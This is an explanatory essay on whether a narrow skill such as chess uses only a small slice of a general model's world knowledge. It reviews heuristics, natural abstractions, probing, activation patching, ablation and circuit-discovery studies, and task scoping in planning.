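# How much of a general model's world knowledge a narrow skill uses

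## A chess player's heuristics and the world model behind them

A world model is the part of a mind or a machine that represents how things are and how they change. A person's world model includes things as varied as the layout of the kitchen, the moods of friends and what happens to a dropped glass. The term means much the same in artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) describes a simplified internal representation of the environment, which a system can use to evaluate decisions before acting on them. A large language model, trained on an enormous range of text, has to represent something about chess openings, tax law and Portuguese verbs. Any single skill seems to need only a small part of this knowledge. How small is an open question, and it matters to anyone who hopes to find a trained system's goal and replace it without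 wrecking the system's knowledge.

### The grandmaster

Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems must work inside), uses chess as an example in *Convergence Towards World-Models* (2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum. A grandmaster knows many things unrelated to chess, such as the price of coffee in the tournament hall, but she plays using chess-specific heuristics, learned rules of the form "in a situation like this, do that". According to Ruthenis, these rules draw only on the part of her world model that concerns the current game, namely the moves so far and the moves that either player may make next. For example, she might answer a particular sequence of moves by the opponent, and the continuation it seems to prepare, with a memorised reply.

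Later the same year, in *Value Formation* (2022), Ruthenis described a single chess heuristic that takes data about the current game from the world model and computes a move from those data alone. This claim is stronger than the first, because many small rules with narrow triggers could still use an occasional fact from outside the game, while a single heuristic that handles the whole game using only game data could not. Ruthenis adds that the algorithms for good chess should be much the same in every player, whatever the player wants from winning, because they refer only to chess.

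All of this is conjecture about structure. Ruthenis reports no measurements, such as an experiment on grandmasters, a count of variables, or an analysis of what a trained network's chess moves depend on. The example illustrates a definition, and it persuades mostly because it matches how concentration feels. But strong players sometimes use knowledge of their opponent as well as the position, as when they choose a sharp line over a quiet one because they know the opponent panics when short of time.

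### The formal version

Ruthenis models the environment as a causal graph. Each node xᵢ holds one variable, and arrows run from causes to effects. Time moves in steps, and at every step each node takes a new value that depends on its own old value and on the old values of its parents, the nodes with arrows into it:

xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ( xᵢ(t), parents of xᵢ at time t )

An agent in this environment can see some nodes (the observables) and set others (the actionables). Its reward depends on certain nodes, which it may not be able to see. At first it doesn't know how the graph's nodes are connected, so it can only have rules that go directly from observables to actions, such as "if the light is bright, close your eyes." With experience it learns to infer the values of hidden nodes, and then it can have rules about those too. A chess player's observables are patches of light on the retina, so "there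 is a bishop on c4" already refers to an inferred node.

The world model at time t, M(t), is a probability distribution over the state of the environment, given the agent's information. Ruthenis writes M[a:b] for the sequence of these distributions from time a to time b, which can include the past and the predicted future. A slice is any subset of M[a:b], meaning some of the variables at some of the times. For example, the contents of the square e4 now and after each of the last three moves are a slice.

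A heuristic then consists of two functions. The function c tests a condition on a slice and returns 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. When c returns 0, the function g supplies actions to put things right:

if c( slice of M[a:b] ) = 0, then do g( M[a:b] )

In this formula, the test c takes only a slice of the world model, but g takes the whole model. A heuristic could fit the definition even if its trigger depended on three squares and its response depended on everything the agent knows, including what it knows about coffee. The definition therefore doesn't imply the claim in the grandmaster example that her moves depend on only a few of the variables available to her. The example needs the tighter definition Ruthenis gives later in the essay, in which heuristics map a slice to a set of actions.

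What happens inside g can vary a great deal. It may return the same action every time. It may be a lookup table, like a memorised opening, or a longer calculation on the values of a few nodes. The case that interests Ruthenis most is a planning loop:

g( M ) = a set of actions A such that c( run( M, A ) ) = 1

Here "run" rolls the world model forward on the assumption that the agent takes actions A. The loop proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the result, applies the test c to it, and repeats until some sequence passes. The test that triggered the heuristic therefore also serves as its goal. In chess the goal might be "the grandmaster wins the game", or just "the opponent's tactic is countered". The search may also be what Ruthenis calls niche, meaning that the loop can search only within one cluster of nodes, such as the model of chess.

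Chess suits this restriction unusually well because the current position and the next move completely determine the following position. A search can therefore run twenty moves deep without information from outside the model. In most environments, a forecast covers less with each step, because a node's next value depends on its parents, and nodes at the edge of the model have parents outside it. In Ruthenis's notation, a model that reaches d links out from the agent's observations and actions yields a prediction that reaches only d − 1 links one step later. In chess, only the opponent's choice of move has causes outside the model, in the opponent's head. A player can deal with this by always assuming the best reply, but will then never set a trap for a particular opponent.

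Ruthenis admits that the definition is circular as it stands. The model M[a:b] covers future steps, which depend on what the agent does, but the heuristic is supposed to work out what the agent does. One way round this is to use a placeholder future in which the agent takes some default action or none. Chess players do something similar when they imagine passing their turn and ask what the opponent would threaten. Another way is to let one heuristic propose a plan and a second one correct it.

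### How small the slice is

In the current position, each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, which makes 13 possibilities per square. That allows 13⁶⁴, or roughly 2 × 10⁷¹, arrangements. Specifying one of them takes 64 × log₂ 13, or about 237 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The number of bits needed is actually lower, because the count includes impossible boards, such as those with nine white kings or with pawns on the back rank.

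The rules also depend on a few things the board does not show. Whose turn it is takes one bit, and castling rights take four. The possibility of an en passant capture (a pawn's right, for one move only, to take a pawn that has just advanced two squares) takes a little over three. Together with the board, these come to about 245 bits, spread over some 70 variables. A player can also claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the game's history matters too. Eight bits are more than enough to identify a legal move, so a game of forty moves a side fits into 640 bits, about as much as a line of typed text, and that record also determines the current position.

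No one has counted the variables in a general world model, human or artificial. If such a model had a million variables, a figure used only for illustration, the 70 variables of a chess position would make up 0.007 per cent of it. If it had ten million, they would make up 0.0007 per cent.

These numbers describe the state of a game but not the knowledge needed to play well. Writing down openings, endgame technique and how to spot weak squares would take far more than a line of text. In Ruthenis's scheme, much of that knowledge is in the heuristics themselves, in the functions c and g, so a skill can be large even if it uses only a tiny slice of the world model.

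The claim that capable systems have broad world models is better supported than the claim that a narrow skill uses only a small part of them. Ruthenis argues that a system in training can't tell in advance which features of its environment affect its reward, so it does best to learn as many as it can. But a reader's comment on *Convergence Towards World-Models* points out that a system that always needs the same piece of information can safely ignore the rest. A program that only plays chess is such a case, so the argument doesn't imply that it would learn about coffee.

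Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt went further with a theorem, which *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* (2024) explains informally. If an agent keeps its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible result) low even when someone intervenes on the environment in various ways, an observer who asks it the right questions can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from its answers. A robust agent must therefore have learned such a model, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of the model goes into any one decision, which is what the grandmaster example is about.

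### Why heuristics might attach to concepts

A bigger world model also makes good heuristics harder to find. A rule might depend on any subset of the model's variables, and n variables have 2ⁿ subsets. That is about 10²¹ subsets for the 70 variables of a chess position, and a number with about 300,000 digits for a million variables. Training cannot try them all, and Ruthenis expects it to settle on rules about high-level concepts, based on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

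Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, starts from the fact that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it usually fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For example, an engineer predicting how a tank of gas will affect the machine around it needs the gas's temperature, pressure and volume, but not the details of individual molecules. Wentworth hypothesizes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will arrive at approximately the same ones. Ruthenis gave a more statistical version in *Research Agenda* (2025), in which the low-level parts are independent of one another given the high-level state. For example, someone can use the state of the economy to work out how a recession will affect one company, without modelling every other firm.

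A chess tactic shows why a rule would attach to such a summary. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. Knights, queens and even pawns can fork from almost anywhere on the board, so a rule about forks written in terms of raw squares would need an enormous list of cases. If the world model already has a variable for "the opponent is preparing a fork", perhaps because it helps to predict the opponent's next move, the rule can stay simple and just test that variable. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Ruthenis makes the general point that a rule as simple as closing one's eyes against bright light can produce very complex behaviour when it is attached to a sufficiently abstract node.

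Chess concepts are less clearly good summaries in Wentworth's sense. The hypothesis concerns the physical world, where most details have little effect far away. On a chessboard, distant details often still matter. Moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning fork into a move that loses a knight for nothing. A player who relies on the concept "fork" still has to check the squares, and a heuristic that includes this check uses far more than one variable.

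Readers have also questioned the hypothesis itself. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one objected that cultures and academic fields categorize the world differently even though human brains are nearly identical. Another cited traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by picturing a reference island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and the navigators had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above. Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions. For example, islanders near the equator may have no concept of snow. He claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have the concept of snow will not have subtly different versions of it.

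The first objector distinguished the claim that compact, useful summaries exist from the stronger claim that every mind converges on a single set of them. The grandmaster example needs only the weaker claim, because her heuristics could depend on very few variables even if they used concepts that no one else has. Someone who wants to find "the opponent's tactic" inside a machine needs something closer to the stronger claim, which remains unsettled. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's programme, formally proves several of its theoretical results but criticises its progress and research methods.

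### From the graph to a neural network

A neural network lacks the labelled nodes of Ruthenis's graph, so anyone testing the conjecture on a real network has to restate it in terms of the network's own parts.

A neural network is made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, often after turning negative totals into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the numbers the neurons produce, called activations, change with each input. A chess network, for example, has the same parameters on move 1 and move 40 but different activations. Fine-tuning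 trains a finished network further, starting from its existing parameters instead of random ones. It usually uses a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as chess games for a network first trained on general text.

The nearest thing to a variable of the world model is a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French" or "White has a bishop on c4". Many researchers accept what *Decoding Chess Mastery* (2024), a paper on chess-playing language models, calls the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks encode important concepts linearly, meaning that the right weighted sum of activations is enough to recover a feature.

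These features may not form a single store. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from language models of the time suggests they don't. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but it did not mention the tower when the subject was Rome. A network with all its facts about Rome in one place should have done so. Ruthenis still suspects that researchers had overlooked a unified world model or that more capable systems would develop one, because facts from one domain keep turning out to matter in another, as they would for an AI that argued with its opponent during a chess game.

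Networks can store more features than they have neurons by having features share neurons, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative can store three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation then measures the first feature. If only the first feature is present, the activation is 1. If only the second is present, the activation is −0.5, which the next layer can correct to 0 by cutting off negative values. But if the first and second are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), so the measurement of the first feature drops from 1 to 0.5. A bishop on c4 and a Portuguese verb seldom appear together, so a network that shares neurons between them rarely makes this error.

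The first neuron in this example takes part in all three features. A chess skill that depended on only one of them would still use a neuron that carries the other two, and deleting that neuron to remove the verb feature would also damage the bishop feature. Many neurons can therefore matter to a skill even if it depends on very few variables.

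## What it means for a skill to use a piece of knowledge

A grandmaster who learned her openings from Russian books needed Russian to become a strong player, but she doesn't need it during a game. Whether her chess uses her Russian depends on what "uses" means. The word is just as ambiguous for a neural network, where a skill and a piece of knowledge can be related in at least five ways, each with its own test. The table lists them for a network that plays chess. Ablating a component, such as a neuron or a group of neurons, means replacing its value with one unrelated to the current input.

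| Relation | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | An observer can read the knowledge from the network's activations | Linear probe |
| Influential | Changing the knowledge changes the moves | Activation patching |
| Necessary | Play gets worse without the knowledge | Ablating the components that carry it, singly or together |
| Sufficient | Play survives with only this knowledge left | Ablating everything else |
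| Needed in training | The network could not have learned to play without the knowledge | Retraining without it |

A skill can depend heavily on parameters that fine-tuning did not change. Fine-tuning the network on chess may change the parameters that hold the knowledge, but that is a sixth relation, which people often mistake for one of these five.

### Decoding a variable

To build a linear probe for "White has a bishop on c4", a researcher runs the network on a few thousand positions and records the activations at some layer for each one as a list of numbers, h. She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive when the bishop is there and negative when it isn't, leaving the network's own parameters unchanged. If the probe also works on positions she didn't use for fitting, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

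This procedure does not show that the rest of the network uses the information. A language model that has read the record of a famous game may well carry the players' names in its activations while it picks a move, and a probe would find the names whether or not they affected the move. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, distinguishes what a model represents from how it combines that information to produce behaviour.

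Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on the same neurons. In RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, they set each neuron's threshold at its average activation over a training set. They treated an activation above the threshold as predicting one answer, such as "this review is positive", and one below it as predicting the other. On one sentiment task the best single neuron was right 91.6 per cent of the time, against 91.8 per cent for the whole model. That score shows only that the answer can be decoded from the neuron, so they also added random noise to the highest-scoring neurons. Performance fell much further than when they added noise to neurons in random order.

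### Changing, removing and isolating it

Adding noise to a neuron disturbs everything it carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a more selective method, which uses two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every activation of interest shows which ones carry information about the landmark. It can't show where the model represents anything the two prompts share, such as that they are in English. To find where the model represents the language, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian prompt about the Colosseum.

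Copying an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run ("noising") tests whether the activation is necessary to keep the behaviour, while copying it from the normal run into an altered one ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Suppose a component C gives the right answer only if A and B both work. Noising either A or B breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the answer, but noising either one alone has no effect because the other still works.

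A successful denoising run also does not show that the restored component can produce the answer without other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (a component that moves information from one word's position to another's) moves information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's value restores the answer, but that value came from a run in which the head had already supplied the information the neuron needs.

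The stricter test of sufficiency is to keep a set of connected components and ablate all the others. If the model still carries out the behaviour, the set is called a circuit. Researchers can then check that the circuit is also necessary by ablating it and leaving everything else in place, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

Dependence also doesn't always carry through a chain, so A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but she would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. In the same way, a chess move might depend on the variable "the opponent is preparing a fork", and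 that variable on the position of a certain pawn, although moving the pawn wouldn't change the choice of move. The number of variables behind the move therefore depends on whether we count those that only help to compute other variables. Mueller recommends including at least some of them, because an explanation without them leaves out where the fork variable came from.

### What to put in place of the old value

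All common kinds of ablation don't change the network's parameters, and they let later components recompute from the altered value. They differ in what they preserve of the ablated component.

Zero ablation sets the component to 0 on every input and preserves nothing. Mean ablation replaces the component's value with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes the differences between those inputs but keeps whatever the component signals on all of them. If the reference set consists of chess positions, the average still carries the signal that the input is a game of chess, but an average over all kinds of text would remove most of that signal. Resampling ablation replaces the component's value with its value on another input, drawn at random. This preserves the range of values and how often each occurs, but the new value no longer matches the other components' values, which still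 come from the original input.

Replacing activations can itself disrupt a network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that zeros and averages both push a network too far from activations it could actually produce. In an example Mueller credits to Neel Nanda, the values of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average lies at the centre, which is a combination of values they never take.

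Li and Janson (2024) tried to measure this harm in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish deletion, the loss of information that later components needed, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing can make the model treat an input as a different one, or produce a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least damage on the task. Any constant deletes all the information that the component carried about the input. If zeros, averages or resampled values do more damage than the best constant, the excess must therefore come from spoofing.

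They tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a task used in most studies of circuits. In indirect object identification, or IOI, the model reads text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation, 17.7 per cent of that under resampling and 11.1 per cent of that under zero ablation. So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage measured by zero ablation came from inserting the zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly reports that zero ablation was so disruptive that the researchers had to keep more components to maintain performance.

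### Training and fine-tuning

Patching and ablation test only what knowledge the finished network uses. To find out what it had to learn first, researchers have to train a new network with the same design and the same chess games, but without the material that teaches the knowledge in question, and see whether it reaches the same level. For a large language model, this costs about as much as training the original, and it is hard to remove a topic cleanly from a huge amount of text. The experiment is therefore practical mainly for small networks, such as those that learn parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones).

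Evidence that takes less compute to gather can show when a component became useful. Wang and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to each task by prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors placed in front of the input and freezes all the model's parameters. Even when random vectors replaced the trained ones, some neurons predicted the answers far better than chance. The neurons found through prompt tuning also mattered under two other fine-tuning methods that freeze the neurons' weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that these neurons most likely arose in the original training. The model may still not have had to acquire them to do the task, since another training run might have produced a different solution.

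The experiment also shows that parameter changes can be a misleading measure of what a skill uses. Prompt tuning changed none of RoBERTa's parameters, which would suggest that the skill uses none of them, but adding noise to particular neurons damaged it. Fine-tuning can make the same measure too high, because it can change parameters that the new skill didn't need changed. Grafting, which copies selected fine-tuned parameters into the original model, can separate the changes that mattered from those that didn't, but it misses everything the skill relies on that was already in the original model.

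### A model with 1,000 variables

In a real network nobody knows the true dependence in advance, so it helps to work through an artificial case where it is known. Suppose a model stores 1,000 variables, x1 to x1000, and its skill is to output

max(a, b) + x2·x3

where a and b are two copies of x1, which is never negative. Counting both copies, the model has 1,001 components. Let x1 be 1, 5 or 9, equally often, and let x2 and x3 each be 1, 2 or 3. For the input x1 = 5, x2 = 2 and x3 = 3, the output is 5 + 6 = 11.

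The model stores all 1,000 variables, so probes can decode them all, but its output depends only on x1, x2 and x3. If x1 rises from 5 to 9 in the input, both copies of x1 change and the output rises to 15. Changing any variable from x4 onwards does not affect the output.

Suppose a researcher zeroes one component at a time. Zeroing x2 or x3 makes the product zero, so the output falls to 5. Zeroing a leaves the output at max(0, 5) + 6 = 11, and so does zeroing b. If she stopped here, she would conclude that the skill uses x2 and x3 but not x1. The output falls to 6 only when she zeroes a and b together. To be sure of catching every such pair, she would have to test all 500,500 possible pairs. If the model held a third copy of x1, she would need to test sets of three, of which there are about 167 million.

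Mean ablation, unlike zero ablation, does detect a. The average of x1 is 5, so when x1 is 1, replacing a with its mean makes the model compute max(5, 1), and the output is 4 too high. In Li and Janson's terms this effect is pure spoofing, because b still holds the correct value and the false value in a overrides it. Optimal ablation would set a to some number no greater than 1, which would cause no error, so it would miss a just as zero ablation did. The result of patching also depends on the choice of inputs. In a run where x1 is 5, copying the value 1 into a leaves the output unchanged, while copying in 9 raises it by 4.

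Suppose next that x3 is 3 in every test input. Mean ablation and resampling then both replace 3 with 3, so they miss x3, while zero ablation still detects it. Neither result is simply wrong, because x3 does not distinguish one test input from another, yet the model would fail without it.

If we keep only a, x2 and x3 and zero the other 998 components, the output is correct on every input, so these three are sufficient. So are b, x2 and x3. The model therefore has two circuits of three components each. On its own, each circuit needs all three components to give the right output on every input. The model's behaviour gives no basis for calling one of them the real circuit.

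### Unit, inputs and tolerance

Depending on the method, then, the toy skill uses 100 per cent of the model's variables, 0.3 per cent of them, or 0.2 per cent of its components. The question "what fraction does it use?" has no answer until someone has chosen a unit to count, a distribution of inputs D and a tolerated loss of performance ε. For sufficiency, the definition would be:

fraction used = (number of units in S) / (number of units in the model)

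Here S is the smallest set of units that keeps performance on D within ε of the full model's when a researcher ablates all other units. The researcher must also choose the kind of ablation and the measure of performance.

The toy model shows why the tolerance ε matters. If x2 and x3 were both around 100, their product would be around 10,000, and leaving out x1 would change the output by less than 0.1 per cent. The skill would then use two variables at a tolerance of 1 per cent, but three at a tolerance of zero. The inputs matter as much as ε, because if x3 were always 0, the skill would no longer depend on x2.

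In real models, the choice of unit can reverse the conclusion. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. It analysed each model once as large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, 234 to 1,188 per model) and once as single neurons (at least 229,376 per model). For each example, it selected the 10% of units estimated to be most important. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

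The task circuit covered 88.6 per cent of the parts selected for a typical example when those parts were large components, but only 3.9 per cent when they were neurons. The large components were hardly specific to their task, however. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did, compared with 29.4 points for neurons. Researchers studying these models could therefore find either a stable set of parts that almost every skill needs or specialised parts that change from one example to the next, depending on whether they look at large components or neurons. These figures come from zero ablation, but the contrast held when Li and Subramani repeated the work with averages instead of zeros.

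Superposition would explain part of this, since two tasks can rely on different features in the same block of neurons. Counting features instead of neurons helped little in the one model on which Li and Subramani tried it. They used a tool that splits activations into separate features, and the feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. They also chose the tenth used in their method, so the size of their circuits doesn't measure how much of a model a skill needs.

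*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. The researchers found a circuit for each variant separately, then tried it on the other variant. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Someone who measures "the" IOI circuit on one kind of sentence may therefore be measuring something narrower than IOI.

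The kind of ablation can change the size of the circuit found several-fold. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the automated search ACDC to GPT-2 on the IOI task, with the same cut-off throughout. When they replaced removed connections with values from other inputs, the circuits averaged 353 connections, or 1.1 per cent of the total. When they used zeros, the average was 2,195, or 6.8 per cent, although these larger circuits were slightly less accurate (87.5 against 90.75 per cent). The method also affects how well the same circuit appears to reproduce the model's behaviour. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the result for the best-known IOI circuit depends on whether one ablates components or connections, whether one uses averages or resampled values, and how many prompts go into the average.

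### Several circuits for one skill

Even after fixing all these choices, a researcher may find more than one circuit that passes, as in the toy model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that the field's own criteria did not single out one explanation of a behaviour in its tests. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could fit the same network. The tests used simple models, so the result may not carry over to language models.

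Chen and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2. They had an algorithm search for a small circuit that performs IOI when everything else is replaced with zeros, then search again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both scored 100 per cent. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those found in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but by their count GPT-2 has roughly 32,500 connections, and two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The actual overlap is therefore about twice the chance level, though still very small.

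Their further claim that no connection is indispensable needs qualification. They ran the search twenty times, and eleven connections appeared in all twenty circuits, which would almost never happen for even one connection if the circuits were chosen at random. Those eleven alone gave over 90 per cent accuracy, and three of them gave 86.7 per cent. When Chen and colleagues excluded those three from the search, it found no circuit for the whole task that scored above 80 per cent. It did find accurate circuits without them once they split the task in two by the order in which the names appear. Whether the three connections are essential to IOI therefore depends on whether the two word orders count as one task.

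They also removed the three connections from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8 per cent or higher when they removed any one connection, but fell to about 31 per cent, worse than chance, when they removed any two. This looks like the case of the two copies of x1, where testing one component at a time finds nothing. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated a case in a large language model where several causes were active at once and each was enough by itself. The known cases involved backup components, which stay largely idle until another component fails. Those cases are easier to detect because a backup usually makes up only part of the loss, about 70 per cent in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

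The GPT-2 result is close to the missing case but doesn't quite settle the matter. Accuracy on IOI depends only on which of two names gets the higher probability, so removing one connection could halve the right name's lead and leave accuracy at 99.9 per cent. Mueller expects most causes in a network to add up in this way. If so, a finer measure would detect each of them separately.

More circuits also pass when the test of performance is looser. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word with circuits that only had to get the IOI answer right. The least similar pair overlapped by 34 per cent in the first group and 6.4 per cent in the second.

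Some of the variety comes from the search rather than the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces part of it to importance scores that vary from input to input even when researchers compute them exactly. A cut-off then turns small differences in score into different circuits. Li and Subramani found that two scoring methods applied to the same task produced circuits of large components with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of those methods produced for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

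Better methods can reduce the variation between circuits found in different searches. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) drew four samples of 1,000 examples from the same data and searched for a circuit using each. A modified scoring method made the four circuits more alike without making them noticeably less faithful to the model, though sentences built on different templates still led to different circuits. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search under many settings and counts how often each connection appears, which separates a stable core from connections that depend on the settings and from noise. *CIRCUS* has so far been tried only on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters with short factual prompts.

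Some skills are more stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, uses much the same circuit to make verbs agree with their subjects in English and in Spanish. Even with redundancy, the question can be answered in principle. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, points out that overlapping causes are a problem for every science that relies on interventions, and that the usual remedy is a set of control conditions. In the toy model, the controls would be runs without a, without b, and without both.

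The two circuits in the toy model contain different components but carry the same three variables, so a researcher who found only one of them would still correctly identify the variables the skill uses. The competing circuits in GPT-2 may also carry the same variables as each other. Counting their shared connections can't show whether they do, because two circuits can carry the same variable along entirely different connections.

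## How many variables a task makes relevant

How many variables a skill needs depends first of all on the task. If the best chess move depended only on the 70 or so variables of the position, a player who read nothing else would lose nothing by it. The case for sparse dependence builds on this thought:

1. For a fixed task, the best action depends on only a few of the variables in a broad world model.
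2. A learner with limited memory or computing time does better if it ignores the rest, so training removes them.
3. The finished skill therefore reads only a few variables.

The conclusion needs both premises, because a task can depend on three variables while a network that has learned it uses thirty. This can happen if the other twenty-seven never hurt performance enough for training to remove them.

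### Working backwards from the goal

Automated planning offers a clean test of the first premise. A planning program receives a written list of variables and actions, with the conditions and effects of each action, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent which may face any task needs a model that covers all of them, which makes much of the model irrelevant to each one. An agent in the video game Minecraft has to know about shelter and food, but neither matters while it makes a bed.

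Their algorithm removes irrelevant variables before the search begins. It starts with only the variables in the goal. It then finds the actions that change those variables and adds the variables in those actions' preconditions, repeating this until there is nothing left to add. A variable can stay out if its condition already holds at the start and none of the actions still under consideration can make that condition false. The algorithm also merges actions that differ only in their effects on discarded variables, such as moving a hand north and moving it north while knocking a thermostat.

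Even with a fixed goal, the number of relevant variables depends on the starting situation. In one example, an agent in a playroom wants to frighten a monkey by throwing a ball at a bell. The throw works only while music is playing, and the button that starts the music works only when the lights are on. The room temperature affects nothing else, so it is always irrelevant. The lights are irrelevant if the music is already playing, but if the room starts dark and silent, both the lights and the music matter.

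Kumar and colleagues prove that the reduced problem still contains a best plan for the original one. The proof assumes that only the agent's actions change anything. If someone else switched the music off halfway through, the plan would fail, even though the planner was right to ignore the music when it made the plan.

They report their results as numbers of possible states, which makes the savings look enormous because removing one yes-or-no variable halves the number. The table converts some of these results into the number of bits needed to specify one state.

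| Problem | Bits before scoping | Bits after scoping | Planning time without scoping | Total time with scoping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, dye wool | 451 | 85 | 168 s | 5.1 s |
| Minecraft, make planks | 451 | 85 | 16.0 s | 8.2 s |
| Minecraft, make a bed | 451 | 93 | 3,450 s | 212 s |
| Satellite, problem 7 | 45 | 34 | 689 s | 105 s |
| DriverLog, problem 15 | 71 | 51 | 10.6 s | 13.4 s |
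| Gripper, problem 4 | 24 | 24 | 1.45 s | 1.69 s |

For dyeing wool, scoping cut the number of states by a factor of about 10¹¹⁰ and made planning 33 times as fast, but the task still needed nearly a fifth of the information in the model. That share is far larger than the 0.007 per cent that a chess position would take up in a model of a million variables.

The fraction of variables a task makes relevant depends on the rest of the model as much as on the task. In the playroom, Kumar and colleagues kept adding switches and buttons that the goal did not require. Planning time rose from 8.4 to 38.7 seconds without scoping, but stayed between 6.6 and 6.9 seconds with it, plus at most two seconds for the scoping itself. The task stayed the same while the model grew, so a skill can look sparse just because the model around it is large.

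Some tasks also contain little irrelevant material to remove. The last three problems in the table come from planning competitions. Standard competition problems have so little of it that Kumar and colleagues added some to four of the five domains they tested. They left Gripper unchanged, and scoping removed nothing from it. In the DriverLog problem, scoping took more time than it saved.

A trained network has no written list of conditions and effects, so it would have to learn from examples what it can ignore. Kumar and colleagues mention programs that learn this by training on small problems with the same goal. These programs can't guarantee that a plan will still exist after they remove objects, so they put objects back when planning fails.

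### A model that is only right about value

Training could remove irrelevant variables if a learner did better without them. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis gives the example of an AI that learns to drive. It can ignore planes in the sky, but it should notice heavy clouds, because they predict rain and rain affects visibility. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly when a model that leaves things out is good enough. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards. Many such systems plan by giving each state s a value v(s) and updating it with the formula

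new v(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The expectation depends on the model, which predicts r and s′, and on the policy, the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

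Suppose a clear road is worth 10 to a driver and a blocked road is worth 0. The road ahead will be clear with probability 0.8 and blocked with probability 0.2, and a plane will pass overhead with probability 0.3. A full model predicts all four combinations of road and plane and gives an expected value of 8. A model without planes also gives 8, so the two are equivalent for this driver. If slow traffic is worth 8, a model that always predicts slow traffic is equivalent too, although it is false and works only because its errors cancel out. A model can therefore be good enough for a task without being a small piece of a true world model, which the grandmaster example assumes it is.

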